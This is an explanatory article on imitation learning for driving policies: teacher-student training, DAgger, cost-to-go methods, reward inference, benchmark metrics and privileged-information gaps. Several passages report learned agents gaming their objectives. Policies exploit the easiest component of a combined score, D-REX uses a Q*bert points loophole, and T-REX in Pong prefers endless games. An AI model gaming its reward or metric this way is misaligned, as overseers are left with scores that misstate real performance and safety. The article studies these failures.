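# Can a learned driving policy be more efficient than its expert teacher and just as safe?

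## Policies, teachers and the measures of efficiency and safety

A driving policy is the program that turns what a vehicle observes (camera images, laser scans, its own speed) into steering, throttle and braking, or into a short path for a controller to follow. Engineers often train such policies to copy an expert, and the copy can do better than the expert on some measures. The policy in *TransFuser* (2022) learned to drive in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, by copying an expert program that could read the exact position of every car and pedestrian. In dense traffic, the policy completed 93% of its route distance, compared with 89% for the expert, but it hit other vehicles about nine times as often per kilometre.

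The learned policy achieves higher route completion than its teacher, but it also has more collisions. The harder question is whether a policy can keep the extra progress without the extra collisions.

### Teachers, students and reference drivers

The teacher is the expert that supplies the training examples or corrects the policy while it practises. The student is the policy that learns from the teacher. A reference driver is an expert that researchers compare a policy with but that did not teach it.

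A human driver is the most obvious teacher. Humans can demonstrate driving and also correct the policy's mistakes. When a safety driver takes the wheel, they show the policy what to do at the point where it went wrong. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes several methods that train on such takeovers.

A recorded trajectory, the path that a human once drove, is much easier to obtain but less helpful. It shows only what the human did at each moment, so if the student ends up half a metre to the left of where the human was, the recording doesn't show what to do from there.

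In a simulator, the teacher can be a rule-based planner with privileged information, meaning facts the student lacks, such as the position of a pedestrian behind a parked van. The teacher in *TransFuser* is of this type. It forecasts the outlines of surrounding vehicles up to four seconds ahead and sets its target speed to zero if any of them would overlap its own outline. It needs no cameras because it gets the positions of those vehicles directly from the simulator.

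The remaining type of teacher is a policy that learned by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026) used one such policy, Roach, to teach the system they present in *SAFER*. Roach is a CARLA agent trained for 11.8 million simulator steps. Such a teacher can recommend an action and also estimate how promising a situation is.

Teachers can also form a chain. In *Learning by cheating*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019) trained a privileged network to copy a handcrafted autopilot, then trained a camera-only policy to copy that network. The camera policy's immediate teacher is the network and its indirect teacher is the autopilot, and it could in principle outperform either one without outperforming the other.

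### How the student learns

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce a teacher's actions. Its simplest form is behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning on recorded actions. *Rethinking Closed-loop Training for Autonomous Driving* (2023) credits a system called ALVINN with the first use of behaviour cloning in camera-based driving. In the *TransFuser* version, the network predicts the next four points on the car's path and is trained to reduce the distance between those points and the ones the teacher drove through.

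The weakness of cloning is that the student's errors can compound when it drives. If it turns into a bend slightly late, the car is closer to the kerb than the teacher ever was. The camera image then resembles little in the training data, so the next action is more likely to be wrong too. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a student that errs with probability ε per decision in the situations its teacher encountered can make up to T²ε mistakes over T decisions of its own driving. With ε at 0.1% and T at 100, that is up to ten mistakes, compared with an average of 0.1 if the error rate stayed the same as in training.

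Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The student drives, the teacher labels each state the student reaches with the action the teacher would have taken there, and the student trains again on all the data so far. When the student turns into the bend too late, the data now include the teacher's correction, which is to steer back more sharply. If the teacher can recover from such a mistake within a few steps, the expected cost of the student's errors grows in proportion to T instead of T². DAgger needs a teacher that can choose an action in any state, so a recording of the teacher's driving is not enough. Ross and colleagues tested it on a racing game, with a human expert providing the steering labels.

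Reinforcement learning can train a policy without demonstrations. The policy tries actions in a simulator and shifts towards those that earn more reward. The Roach reward that Qu and colleagues adopted combines the car's speed with a desired speed that drops towards zero near a pedestrian or a red light. For a collision it subtracts 1 plus the car's speed in metres per second, so a crash at 10 m/s reduces the reward by 11. People chose these numbers, which determine how the reward weighs progress against safety.

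Distillation refines a policy with detailed targets from a stronger model. Chen and colleagues used it at junctions, where the camera student received the paths the privileged teacher would take to turn left, turn right and drive straight on, whichever way the car was actually going. A recording would have contained only one of these paths. In practice, researchers combine these methods. Chen and colleagues cloned first and then ran DAgger, and most of the reward-based systems in the survey by Yang and colleagues begin with an imitation-trained policy.

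### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the policy's output does not affect what happens next. The policy receives a recorded moment and outputs a plan, which a program compares with the recording, often by measuring the plan's distance in metres from the path that the human drove. In a closed-loop test, the plan moves the car, and the car's new position determines the policy's next input.

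Distance from the recording is close to useless for deciding whether a student has surpassed its teacher. It is zero when the student reproduces the recording, so a plan better than the human's counts as an error, just as a worse one does. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists this penalty on valid alternatives among the reasons why open-loop and closed-loop tests disagree. Another is that an open-loop test scores the policy only in situations the expert encountered, not in those its own driving would create. Open-loop results still carry some information. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports that researchers at Waymo found that open-loop loss and closed-loop failures follow a power law as data and computing power grow, but only within a single family of network designs.

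Many recent results come from tests that fall between open-loop and closed-loop testing. NAVSIM, a popular benchmark built on recorded human driving, takes a single plan from the model, simulates a few seconds of it, and scores collisions, progress and comfort. The other road users do not react. Yang and colleagues class its first version as open-loop testing with simulation-based measures. The second version adds follow-up views, but a program renders them in advance near the human driver's path, so, as *LaWanle* (2026) points out, a model never receives a view produced by its own plan.

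*DriveE2E* (2025) runs the tested car in closed loop while every other vehicle follows its recorded path. A replayed car does not brake for the car in front, and Qu and colleagues warn that slowing down in such traffic can cause a rear-end contact. The crash then counts against a cautious policy, even though a real driver following behind would probably have prevented it. Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short CARLA routes with one dangerous situation each, avoids this problem by using rules to make the surrounding traffic react, though the traffic is only as realistic as those rules.

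### What the measures miss

Efficiency means how quickly or fully a vehicle completes a trip, and does not include energy use. Safety means avoiding collisions, near-collisions and dangerous rule violations. Researchers have not agreed on a single measure of either.

| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Route completion | Share of the route distance driven | Time: a crawling car can score 100% |
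| Average speed | Distance divided by duration | Whether the speed suited the situation |
| Travel time | Duration of a finished trip | Trips that ended in a crash or a standstill |
| Progress of a plan | Distance gained over a few seconds | Whatever happens after those seconds |
| Blocked rate | Share of trips that end at a standstill | Whether stopping was the right decision |
| Collisions per km | Contacts, adjusted for distance | Severity, fault and near misses |
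| Crash rate per trip | Share of trips with a crash | Exposure: a car that gets stuck early has little chance to crash |
| Time to collision | Seconds until contact if nobody changes course | Dangers that appear when somebody does change course |
| Red lights and stop signs run | Specific rule violations | Dangerous driving that breaks no listed rule |

Whether success rate avoids these gaps depends on what counts as success. In the original CARLA benchmark, as Chen and colleagues explain, a trip succeeded if the car reached its goal within the time the trip would take at 10 km/h. Collisions and red-light violations did not count as failures. A policy could therefore have run every red light and still had a perfect success rate, so Chen and colleagues sensibly counted infractions separately. Bench2Drive, by contrast, fails a route for any penalised infraction, however slight. *PlanT 2.0*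 (2025) notes that the benchmark's success rate therefore does not reflect severity.

Two reasonable measures can also show quite different gaps between the same two drivers. On Bench2Drive, the best student in *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) came within two points of its teacher on the benchmark's combined score (95.2 against 96.8) but trailed by almost ten percentage points on success rate (86.8% against 96.6%).

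### How a combined score can rise while safety falls

CARLA's combined score, the driving score, is route completion multiplied by an infraction score. The infraction score starts at 1, and each offence multiplies it by a fixed factor. *TransFuser* gives the factors as 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object and 0.70 for running a red light. The penalty for a collision does not depend on the speed of impact.

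In a hypothetical example, a broken-down lorry blocks the lane just before the halfway point of a route. The teacher stops behind it and waits until time runs out. Three students do something else. All the figures except the penalty factors are invented.

| Driver | Route completed | Infractions | Infraction score | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 45% | None | 1.00 | 45 |
| Student A | 100% | Hits one vehicle | 0.60 | 60 |
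| Student B | 100% | Hits one pedestrian | 0.50 | 50 |
| Student C | 70% | None | 1.00 | 70 |

All three students outscore the teacher, even though student B runs over a person. Only student C achieves a Pareto improvement, a gain on at least one measure with no loss on any other. In general, a student with k vehicle collisions outscores a teacher with none whenever its route completion times 0.6^k exceeds the teacher's route completion. If the teacher gets stuck at 45% of the route, a student that finishes the route still scores higher with one collision (60%) but not with two (36%).

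The same formula can also give a car a higher score for stopping early. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, calculated the expected driving score of a policy that stops after a fraction x of a route L kilometres long. If infractions shrink the score by an average factor I per kilometre, the expected score is 100 · x · I^(Lx). For a policy with frequent infractions, this peaks well before the end of the route, at x = −1/(L ln I). With their estimates of I = 0.43 and L = 10.3, the expected score was highest if the car stopped after 1.2 km. They programmed their car to stop early, and on routes in an unfamiliar town its driving score rose from 1.08 to 3.73, although its driving had not improved and route completion fell from 50% to 11%. They proposed multiplying route completion by I instead, so that stopping early no longer raises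 the score, and both *PlanT 2.0* and Nguyen and colleagues adopted this normalised score for very long routes.

A combined score can also barely change when some of its components improve and others worsen. When Qu and colleagues added a planner to a cloned policy, route completion rose from 92% to 97%, but red-light violations also rose, from 1.3 to 5.7 per 100 km, and the driving score did not change significantly. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend examining gains component by component, especially because many methods now use a benchmark's combined score as the training reward, which lets a policy raise the total by exploiting whichever component is easiest.

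### The claim to be tested

The claim is that the student is more efficient than its teacher and that its safety is worse by no more than a margin fixed before the test. In symbols, E_S > E_T and C_S ≤ C_T + δ, where E is a measure of efficiency, C is collisions per kilometre, and S and T stand for the student and the teacher. The non-inferiority margin, δ, is the largest increase in C that would still count as no meaningful loss of safety.

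A strict Pareto improvement would set δ to zero on every safety measure. That is the better goal, but no finite test can confirm it, because results vary too much between runs. In *TransFuser*, one trained network's driving score ranged from 44 to 59 over three runs of the same routes. A small margin allows for this noise and still rules out students that are much less safe than their teachers. The student in the opening example would need a δ of more than two vehicle collisions per kilometre, which nobody would accept.

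A learned policy can be compared with its own teacher, a reference driver or other learned policies. Only outperforming the teacher shows that the policy has surpassed what it copied. Outperforming a reference driver may matter more to the public if that driver is an ordinary motorist, but it shows little about imitation. A policy that outperforms other learned policies can still fall well short of every expert involved.

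In the Bench2Drive comparison by Zimmerlin and colleagues, the student completed 67% of the routes without an infraction, twice the figure for the next best learned policy. Its teacher, a rule-based planner called PDM-Lite, completed 92%. PDM-Lite was only a reference driver for the other learned policies, which had learned from a different expert, Think2Drive, that the comparison does not include. Zimmerlin and colleagues attribute part of their student's lead over these policies to its better teacher.

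Some comparisons leave out the teacher. In CARLA, Qu and colleagues report 95% route completion, the highest of the methods they compared, but give no result for Roach, the teacher. They also tested in the MetaDrive simulator, with a teacher they had trained using a published method called CAT. In ordinary traffic, their system covered 79.7% of the road and crashed in 18.6% of trips, compared with 73.0% and 15.5% for CAT. But the CAT figures come from an earlier publication, not from the agent that did the teaching, so they don't measure the teacher's own performance.

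## Theory: how a student can exceed the teacher it imitates

The best-known guarantees for imitation learning limit how much worse a student can be than its teacher, but they allow it to be better. A student can avoid the teacher's random errors, combine the strengths of several teachers, use a measure of performance to improve on the teacher's actions, or infer what the teacher was trying to achieve and do it better. Each method depends on assumptions, which can hold for travel time but fail for collisions.

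### What the guarantees limit

Suppose a trip consists of T decisions, and each has a cost C between 0 and 1, which can stand for delay, for collisions or for a mixture of the two. J(π*) is the expected total cost when the teacher, π*, drives the whole trip, and J(π) is the expected total cost when the student, π, does. As before, ε is the student's error rate in the states the teacher encounters, and any action that differs from the teacher's counts as an error. For behaviour cloning, Ross and colleagues give the bound

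J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

T is squared because errors compound. The student has T chances to make its first mistake and may then incur the full cost at every remaining step. The bound soon becomes too loose to be useful. A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 1,000 in 100 seconds. With an error rate of 0.1%, the extra term is 1,000, which is already the maximum possible total cost.

For DAgger, the bound is

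J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + O(1)

Here π̂ is the best policy from N rounds of training, and ε_N is the lowest average error that any single policy of the chosen type could achieve on the states from all N rounds. O(1) is a term that does not grow with the length of the trip. The key quantity is u, the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the trip if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If the cost is delay, u is usually small, since a good teacher soon makes up for one hesitation. If one action can cause a crash that ruins the rest of the trip, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than the one for cloning.

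The extra cost of cloning can grow in proportion to T instead of its square. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows this for cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises the student more heavily the less probability it gave to the teacher's action. The result requires that the teacher always acts the same way in the same state and that the student uses one network, capable of representing the teacher's policy, for the whole trip. If the teacher acts partly at random, quadratic growth is unavoidable without further assumptions. The analysis covers any teacher policy, good or bad.

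All these bounds put a ceiling on the student's cost, and none puts a floor under it. An identity that Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher*, use in their proofs shows what the bounds leave out:

J(π) − J(π*) = T · E[Q*(s, π) − Q*(s, π*)]

Q*(s, π) is the expected cost of the rest of the trip if the student chooses the action in state s and the teacher drives from then on. Q*(s, π*) is the same cost if the teacher chooses that action too. E is the average over the states that the student encounters. The student beats the teacher whenever the average of Q*(s, π) − Q*(s, π*) is negative, meaning that its departures from the teacher's choices lower the expected cost on average. To derive the DAgger bound, Ross and colleagues treat every departure as the worst possible one, so even a departure that saves time counts as a mistake that adds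 u to the cost. The same departures can lower J when C measures delay and raise it when C measures collisions.

### Removing random errors

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) defines transcendence as a model earning a higher average reward than the best of the experts who produced its training data. The paper proves that exact imitation cannot achieve this when the data are unlimited and every expert is equally likely to label any given input. Under those conditions, the model learns the average of the experts' action probabilities. Its expected reward is therefore the average of their rewards, which can't exceed the highest of them and, with a single teacher, equals that teacher's reward.

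The result depends on how the model picks its actions. A model that samples takes each action as often as its teachers did. Lowering a setting called the temperature makes the likely actions even more likely, and near zero the model almost always takes the most likely one. With several experts, this amounts to a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues prove that sufficiently low temperatures produce transcendence if and only if always taking the most likely action would score higher than the best expert.

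In the simplest case, a single noisy expert picks at random from all available actions with probability ρ and otherwise takes the best one. The best action remains the most likely for any ρ below 1, so the student always recovers it.

The researchers tested the idea on chess. Their models, with 50 million parameters each, learned to predict the next move in human games from a collection of about a billion on the website Lichess. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000, another up to 1,300, and a third up to 1,500. The researchers rated each model by having it play 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and 1,300 both reached a rating of around 1,500. The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass its teachers.

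The improvement was concentrated in a few positions. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. Its estimated chance of winning rose by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious blunder, and that a vote removes blunders if different players make different ones.

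They attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity in its training data. In positions common enough to compare, the moves varied less than those in the other two datasets, which left fewer random errors to remove. This explanation fits the measurements, but it is based on only three models. The researchers also acknowledge that the method only removes errors and gives no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of a human expert. In driving, it could remove hesitation, but it couldn't discover a manoeuvre that the teachers hardly ever attempt.

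### A teacher that brakes at junctions

Taking the most likely action can help or harm a driving student, depending on why the teacher brakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a teacher drives through 1,000 junctions that look alike to the student, that each stop adds five seconds, and that the student always takes the teacher's most frequent action.

| Why the teacher brakes | Teacher's stops | Student's stops | Student's time | Hazards the student ignores |
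|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needlessly, at a random 10% of junctions | 100 | 0 | 500 s less | 0 |
| Needlessly, at 60% of junctions | 600 | 1,000 | 2,000 s more | 0 |
| For a real hazard, at 1% of junctions | 10 | 0 | 50 s less | 10 |

The teacher that brakes needlessly 10% of the time fits the noisy-expert model. A teacher that chooses at random between its only two actions, braking and driving on, 20% of the time will brake needlessly in half of those cases, or 10% of the time overall. The student never brakes, which saves 500 seconds without reducing safety.

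When the teacher errs 60% of the time, the wrong action is its most frequent one, so the student brakes at every junction and is slower than the teacher. The noisy-expert result does not cover this teacher, because its errors reflect a habit. Random choices between two actions can't produce errors more than half the time.

The teacher that brakes for real hazards may be relying on privileged information, which the student does not receive. In that case, the student sees 99 examples of driving on for every example of braking, and its inputs are the same in both. It learns not to brake, which saves 50 seconds, but it drives into ten dangerous situations at full speed. In its training data, the necessary braking differs from needless braking only in being rarer.

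Sampling would hardly help. A student that brakes at a random 1% of these junctions stops as often as the teacher and loses as much time, but on average it fails to brake for 9.9 of the ten hazards. Braking as often as the teacher is therefore poor evidence of safety, since the student may be braking in the wrong places.

Many driving policies output a number, such as a target speed, instead of choosing between separate actions. If training minimises the squared error of that number, the student learns the teacher's average action. A student of the 10% teacher would brake at every junction with a tenth of the teacher's force. Averaging spreads the teacher's errors across all junctions instead of removing them, as a vote would.

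### Combining several teachers

A student that learns from several teachers can outperform all of them, even if each teacher is competent only in some situations. Zhang and colleagues prove this for experts who each choose correctly in their own area and at random everywhere else. The random choices scatter across the possible actions, so the correct action still gets the most votes.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways a model can outperform its teachers. In skill denoising, the teachers' independent errors cancel out. In skill selection, the model follows whichever teacher is better on each input. In skill generalization, it combines what different teachers know to handle an input that none of them could handle alone. To test denoising, they trained GPT-2, a small language model, on statements by simulated experts about fictional people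 and places. With 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts right, the model completed over 80% of the test statements correctly. The experts' errors were independent by design, which is a generous assumption for drivers. For example, if most drivers roll through stop signs, a student that follows the majority will always roll through them too.

Skill selection can work even when teachers share misconceptions, but the better teacher has to supply more of the examples. For two teachers, a and b, Abreu and colleagues give the condition

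E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0

where r is a teacher's expected reward on an input and g is the probability that an example of this input came from that teacher. Suppose that one teacher is better on motorways and the other in towns, that both settings are equally common, and that the better teacher's reward is always higher by 1. If each supplies 80% of the examples in the setting where it is better, the expression equals 0.6 and the condition holds. If both supply half the examples everywhere, it equals zero and the student gains nothing by copying the mixture. The condition is necessary but not sufficient. By itself it ensures only that an exact copy of the mixture beats the average of the two teachers, which may still be below the better one.

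Often nobody knows which teachers are good. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) try to estimate how good each teacher is from the demonstrations. They treat each teacher as a mixture, in unknown proportions, of one optimal and one suboptimal way of acting. They train a classifier to predict which teacher produced each action, then use the differences between teachers to estimate the proportions and the probability that a given action is optimal. They base the reward for further training on that probability.

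On simulated control tasks, this method did about as well as training on the optimal demonstrations alone, even when only 5–15% of each demonstrator's behaviour was optimal. However, it sorts actions into two groups without identifying the better one, so a person or other expert must label at least one example. Among drivers, the two groups might be the hasty and the cautious, and the label would then determine which group the student imitates.

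### Using cost to improve on the teacher's actions

Methods that count disagreements treat every disagreement with the teacher as equally bad. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, give the example of a road along the edge of a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert would just go straight, which is easy to predict. A student that only minimises disagreements might therefore learn to drive off the cliff.

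The AggreVaTe algorithm trains the student on the cost of the rest of the trip, called the cost-to-go. The student drives until a randomly chosen moment and tries an action, then the teacher takes over and finishes the trip. The algorithm records the remaining cost. After many such trials, the student learns to choose the action that would give the lowest remaining cost if the teacher finished the trip.

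This amounts to one step of improvement on the teacher. By the identity given earlier, a student that always finds the lowest-cost action cannot do worse than the teacher, and it does better if it reaches states where the teacher's choice is not the lowest-cost one. Ross and Bagnell prove a weaker guarantee, that after enough rounds the student's cost exceeds the teacher's by at most Tε_class, where ε_class is how far the best available policy falls short of always choosing the lowest-cost action.

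A student trained with penalties for delay and crashes can improve on the teacher that brakes needlessly 60% of the time. Its trials end five seconds sooner when it drives on, so it learns to drive on. When 1% of junctions have hazards that only the teacher can see, driving on still saves five seconds but leads to a crash one time in a hundred, assuming that the teacher takes over too late to prevent it. If the penalty for a crash is more than 100 times the penalty for a stop, the student learns to brake at every junction. This is safe, but over 1,000 junctions the student stops 1,000 times and the teacher only ten. As long as the student can't tell which junctions are hazardous, it can match the teacher's speed or the teacher's safety, but not both.

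AggreVaTe can also fail because the teacher is too good. In another of Ross and Bagnell's examples, the driver can take a short, narrow road with cliffs on both sides or a longer, safe one. The teacher drives the narrow road easily and quickly, so its cost-to-go there is low. None of the policies available to the student can stay on that road, although some could drive the safe one. The student learns to take the short road and eventually falls off. Another practical problem is that the student learns an action is dangerous by trying it, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a public road.

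LOLS (Locally Optimal Learning to Search) relies less on the teacher. After each trial action, the teacher completes the task with probability β; otherwise the student does. Chang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the sum of two amounts: β times the student's excess cost over the teacher, and 1 − β times how much the student could still reduce its cost by changing its decisions one at a time. Because that possible reduction can't be negative, a small limit means that the student either performs about as well as the teacher and has little to gain from any single change, or is already much better than the teacher. The limit depends on the policies available to the student and does not always shrink to zero with more training.

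The experiments were on language tasks and on detecting network intrusions. In one, a program worked out the grammatical structure of a sentence step by step, and the teacher chose steps arbitrarily. A student that let this teacher finish every trial linked 75.8% of words correctly, compared with 89.4% for LOLS. With an optimal teacher, LOLS reached 90.5%. LOLS lost little accuracy with the bad teacher because the training data, unlike driving data, contained the correct answer for every sentence, so the algorithm could calculate the exact error in each attempt.

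Checking one change at a time can also miss improvements. To overtake a slow lorry, a car has to pull out and speed up. If neither change helps without the other, a student that stays behind the lorry is locally optimal. In the worst case Chang and colleagues construct, the number of updates needed to reach even a local optimum grows as 2^T, where T is the number of decisions. For 30 decisions, that is roughly a billion updates. *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* (2023) criticises how LOLS mixes the two kinds of trial and proposes using the teacher for a set number of rounds before switching to reinforcement learning.

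### Inferring the teacher's goal

AggreVaTe and LOLS require a predefined cost function. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the reward from the demonstrations. It usually selects a reward under which the teacher's behaviour is nearly optimal, so a student that maximises that reward ends up close to the teacher.

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduces T-REX, a method that starts instead from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. It trains a network to give each moment a reward, so that better demonstrations have higher totals. The student then learns to maximise this reward through reinforcement learning. It can surpass the best demonstration if whatever distinguished the good demonstrations from the bad ones still matters at higher levels of skill.

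T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari video games. In Enduro, a car-racing game, it scored 587, compared with 84 for the best demonstration. In a test with a simulated robot, it tolerated errors in about 15% of the pairwise rankings. But in Hero it scored zero, while the best demonstration scored 13,235. In Pong it learned to prefer long games without a clear winner.

D-REX removes the need for ranked demonstrations. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, clone the teacher, add increasing amounts of random noise to the clone's actions and rank the noisier runs lower. They also prove that the student will beat the demonstrations on average if

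J_best − J_demo > ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖∞ / (1 − γ)

Here J is a total reward, so higher is better. J_best is the highest total any policy could achieve, and J_demo is the average of the demonstrations. ε_Φ measures how far the student's behaviour is from that of the best policy. ‖ε‖∞ is the largest error in the inferred reward in any state, and γ is the discount factor, which sets the weight of future rewards. When γ is 0.99, the condition multiplies the largest error by 200.

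A teacher that is already close to optimal leaves too little room to satisfy this condition. Rare states also count in full, so one badly misjudged situation, such as a child running into the road, can void the guarantee. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the student might still beat the teacher without that guarantee.

D-REX surpassed the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. In one of these, the game Q*bert, it scored 22,544, compared with 850 for the best demonstration, by exploiting a known loophole that allows almost unlimited points. Both the T-REX and D-REX results are from the best of three training runs, so they look somewhat better than a typical run would. Ranking by noise has a further weakness for driving, because a noisier driver will probably be both slower and more dangerous. The ranking therefore shows that progress and safety are good, but not how much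 risk a given gain in speed is worth. If reinforcement learning then pushes the speed beyond anything in the demonstrations, the policy's trade-off between speed and risk rests on a guess.

Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues, in *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization* (2022), aim for behaviour that is better than every human demonstration on every measure, which avoids the need for an exchange rate. Subdominance is the amount by which a student falls short of this. For one demonstration and a set of cost features f_k, such as trip time and the number of near misses, it is

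Σ_k max(0, α_k(f_k(student) − f_k(teacher)) + 1)

The student has to beat the teacher on feature k by a margin of 1/α_k, where α_k is the feature's weight. Suppose the teacher takes 100 seconds and has two near misses, and the margins are ten seconds and one near miss. A student that takes 80 seconds and has four near misses gets 0 for time and 3 for near misses, for a total of 3. Its total would still be 3 if it took only 60 seconds, because extra speed beyond the margin can't compensate for near misses.

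*Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) shows that when the total is zero, the student has achieved a Pareto improvement on the chosen features. This conclusion requires knowing only that less of each feature is better, not how the teacher weighs them. A student that can't reach zero may still accept more of one feature to reduce another. Zero is impossible if a feature is a count of collisions and the teacher had none, because no student can beat the teacher on that feature by any margin, and its term never falls below 1. A continuous measure, such as how close the car came to others, would leave more room for improvement.

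Shah and colleagues used reinforcement learning to minimise subdominance on simulated control tasks. They found that T-REX balanced a pole on a moving cart almost perfectly but moved the cart sideways far more than the demonstrators had, because it optimised only one of the aims. When trained on human demonstrations of landing a spacecraft, their main method scored 193 on average, compared with 173 for the humans, and every rival method scored below zero.

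The choice of features remains a weak point. One version of the method learned its own features from demonstrations labelled acceptable or unacceptable. On the landing task with computer-generated demonstrations, it did better than the demonstrations on all the hand-picked features more often than any other method did. But its average score on the task itself was −269, compared with 113 for the demonstrations.

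## Theory: differences in information and in priorities

The student and teacher often observe different things, and they may prioritize safety, speed and comfort differently. Either difference can make the student faster. An extra cue can help the student find a safe gap in traffic, but the student may also drive faster because it can't observe what made the teacher slow down. Different priorities can save time without making driving less safe, or they can reduce a safety margin that the chosen metric doesn't capture.

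### Cues that the teacher ignores

A rule-based teacher that predicts other cars' movements from their position and speed does not use their turn signals, which a student with cameras can see. *DeepSignals* (2019), which presents a system for reading turn signals from a self-driving car's video, notes that they can give seconds of extra warning.

In an unprotected left turn, a car has to cross the oncoming lane without a green arrow to hold the traffic back. The figures in this example are invented. Of every 100 oncoming cars, 30 signal that they will turn off before they reach the student's path, and 2% of those signals are false. The teacher ignores the signals and waits for every car to pass. A student that trusts them gains 30 × 0.98 = 29.4 gaps, but it also turns in front of 30 × 0.02 = 0.6 cars that drive straight on. A more careful student also waits for the signalling car to slow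 down. It loses a third of the gaps by waiting but detects 90% of the false signals.

| Driver | Gaps gained per 100 oncoming cars | Conflicts added per 100 oncoming cars | Average time between added crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0 | 0 | No added crashes |
| Student that trusts every signal | 29.4 | 0.6 | 83 days |
| Student that also waits for the car to slow | 19.6 | 0.06 | 2.3 years |

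The last column is based on the assumptions that one conflict in 50 ends in a crash and that the car meets 100 oncoming cars a day while waiting to turn left. Both students are more efficient than the teacher, and the careful one gains about 327 gaps per conflict, against 49 for the other. Even so, few people would accept a crash every 2.3 years from a single manoeuvre.

The figures also assume that the student reads every signal correctly. According to *DeepSignals*, the light often covers only a few pixels, other vehicles can hide it, and some blinkers have unusual designs. If the student mistakenly saw a signal on 1% of the 70 cars that weren't signalling, it would turn in front of another 0.7 cars on average. That would more than double the trusting student's conflicts.

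Cloning alone would not teach the student to use the indicators. If the teacher waits for signalling cars just as often as for others, the training data contain no difference for the student to learn. The student needs a measure of cost, as in AggreVaTe, or a different teacher that responds to signals.

The exception is a cue that reveals something the teacher knows by other means. A teacher in a simulator may know every car's route and pull out in front of cars that are about to turn off the road. A student that copies this teacher can learn to rely on the cars' indicators instead. The indicators make up for information the student lacks, but they don't help it outperform the teacher.

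Wider sensor coverage can do the same. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of a driver who looks ahead and listens for horns, and a student that can't hear. In its simplified model, the positions of the surrounding cars determine when a horn sounds. A student with front, rear and side cameras can therefore work out when the driver would hear a horn, and it matches the driver's perfect score of 1. Without the side cameras, every possible policy scores 0.5.

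Motion history is another useful cue, since a few seconds of movement can show whether an oncoming driver is giving way. But it can also mislead a cloned student. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which a teacher knew which of five levers was correct, while the student received only noisy feedback after each pull. In some settings, a student cloned from recordings chose a lever at random and kept pulling it for 2,000 steps, despite the feedback. In the recordings, the teacher's past pulls predicted its next one very well, so the student treated its own first guess as if the teacher had made it. Students that practised and received corrections, as in DAgger, learned to use the feedback whenever it carried any information.

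The equivalent in driving is a student that learns to brake when its brake indicator is already on, which *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) calls a classic example. The indicator predicts the teacher's braking very well, but the student can't use it to decide when to start braking.

### What the teacher knows and the student cannot see

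When the teacher has privileged information, even perfect imitation can produce a bad driver. Let s be the full state of the road and o the part of it that the student observes. Several states can look the same to the student: the road behind a parked van may be empty, or a child may be standing there. The student has to use one set of action probabilities, π_S(a | o), for all of them. Training with the usual logarithmic loss minimises

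−Σ_a E[π_T(a | s) | o] · log π_S(a | o)

for each observation o, where π_T is the teacher's policy. This sum is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the ones in the expectation:

π_S(a | o) = E[π_T(a | s) | o]

The student therefore learns the teacher's behaviour averaged over all the states that it can't tell apart. Weihs, Jain and colleagues prove this in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) and call the difference between the teacher's policy and the student's the imitation gap. More recordings of the same kind don't close the gap, because the average is the exact solution to the training problem. The student that brakes at a random 1% of junctions has learned such an average.

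The average can be far worse than the best the student could do. In an example by Weihs and colleagues, a player faces four doors. One has a combination lock and hides a reward of 1. The other three are unlocked, and one of them hides a reward of 2 while the other two each hide a loss of 2. The teacher knows which door hides the reward of 2 and always opens it. The student learns to pick one of the unlocked doors at random and loses two-thirds of a point on average, although it could have earned 1 by learning the code.

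*Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs* (Warrington, Lavington and colleagues, 2020) tested a more physical version, in which an agent has to get past a frozen lake with a patch of weak ice. The teacher knows where the patch is and walks straight across, for an average reward of 10.66. The student can't see the patch. It could earn 4 by walking around the lake, but it copies the crossing and averages −26.6.

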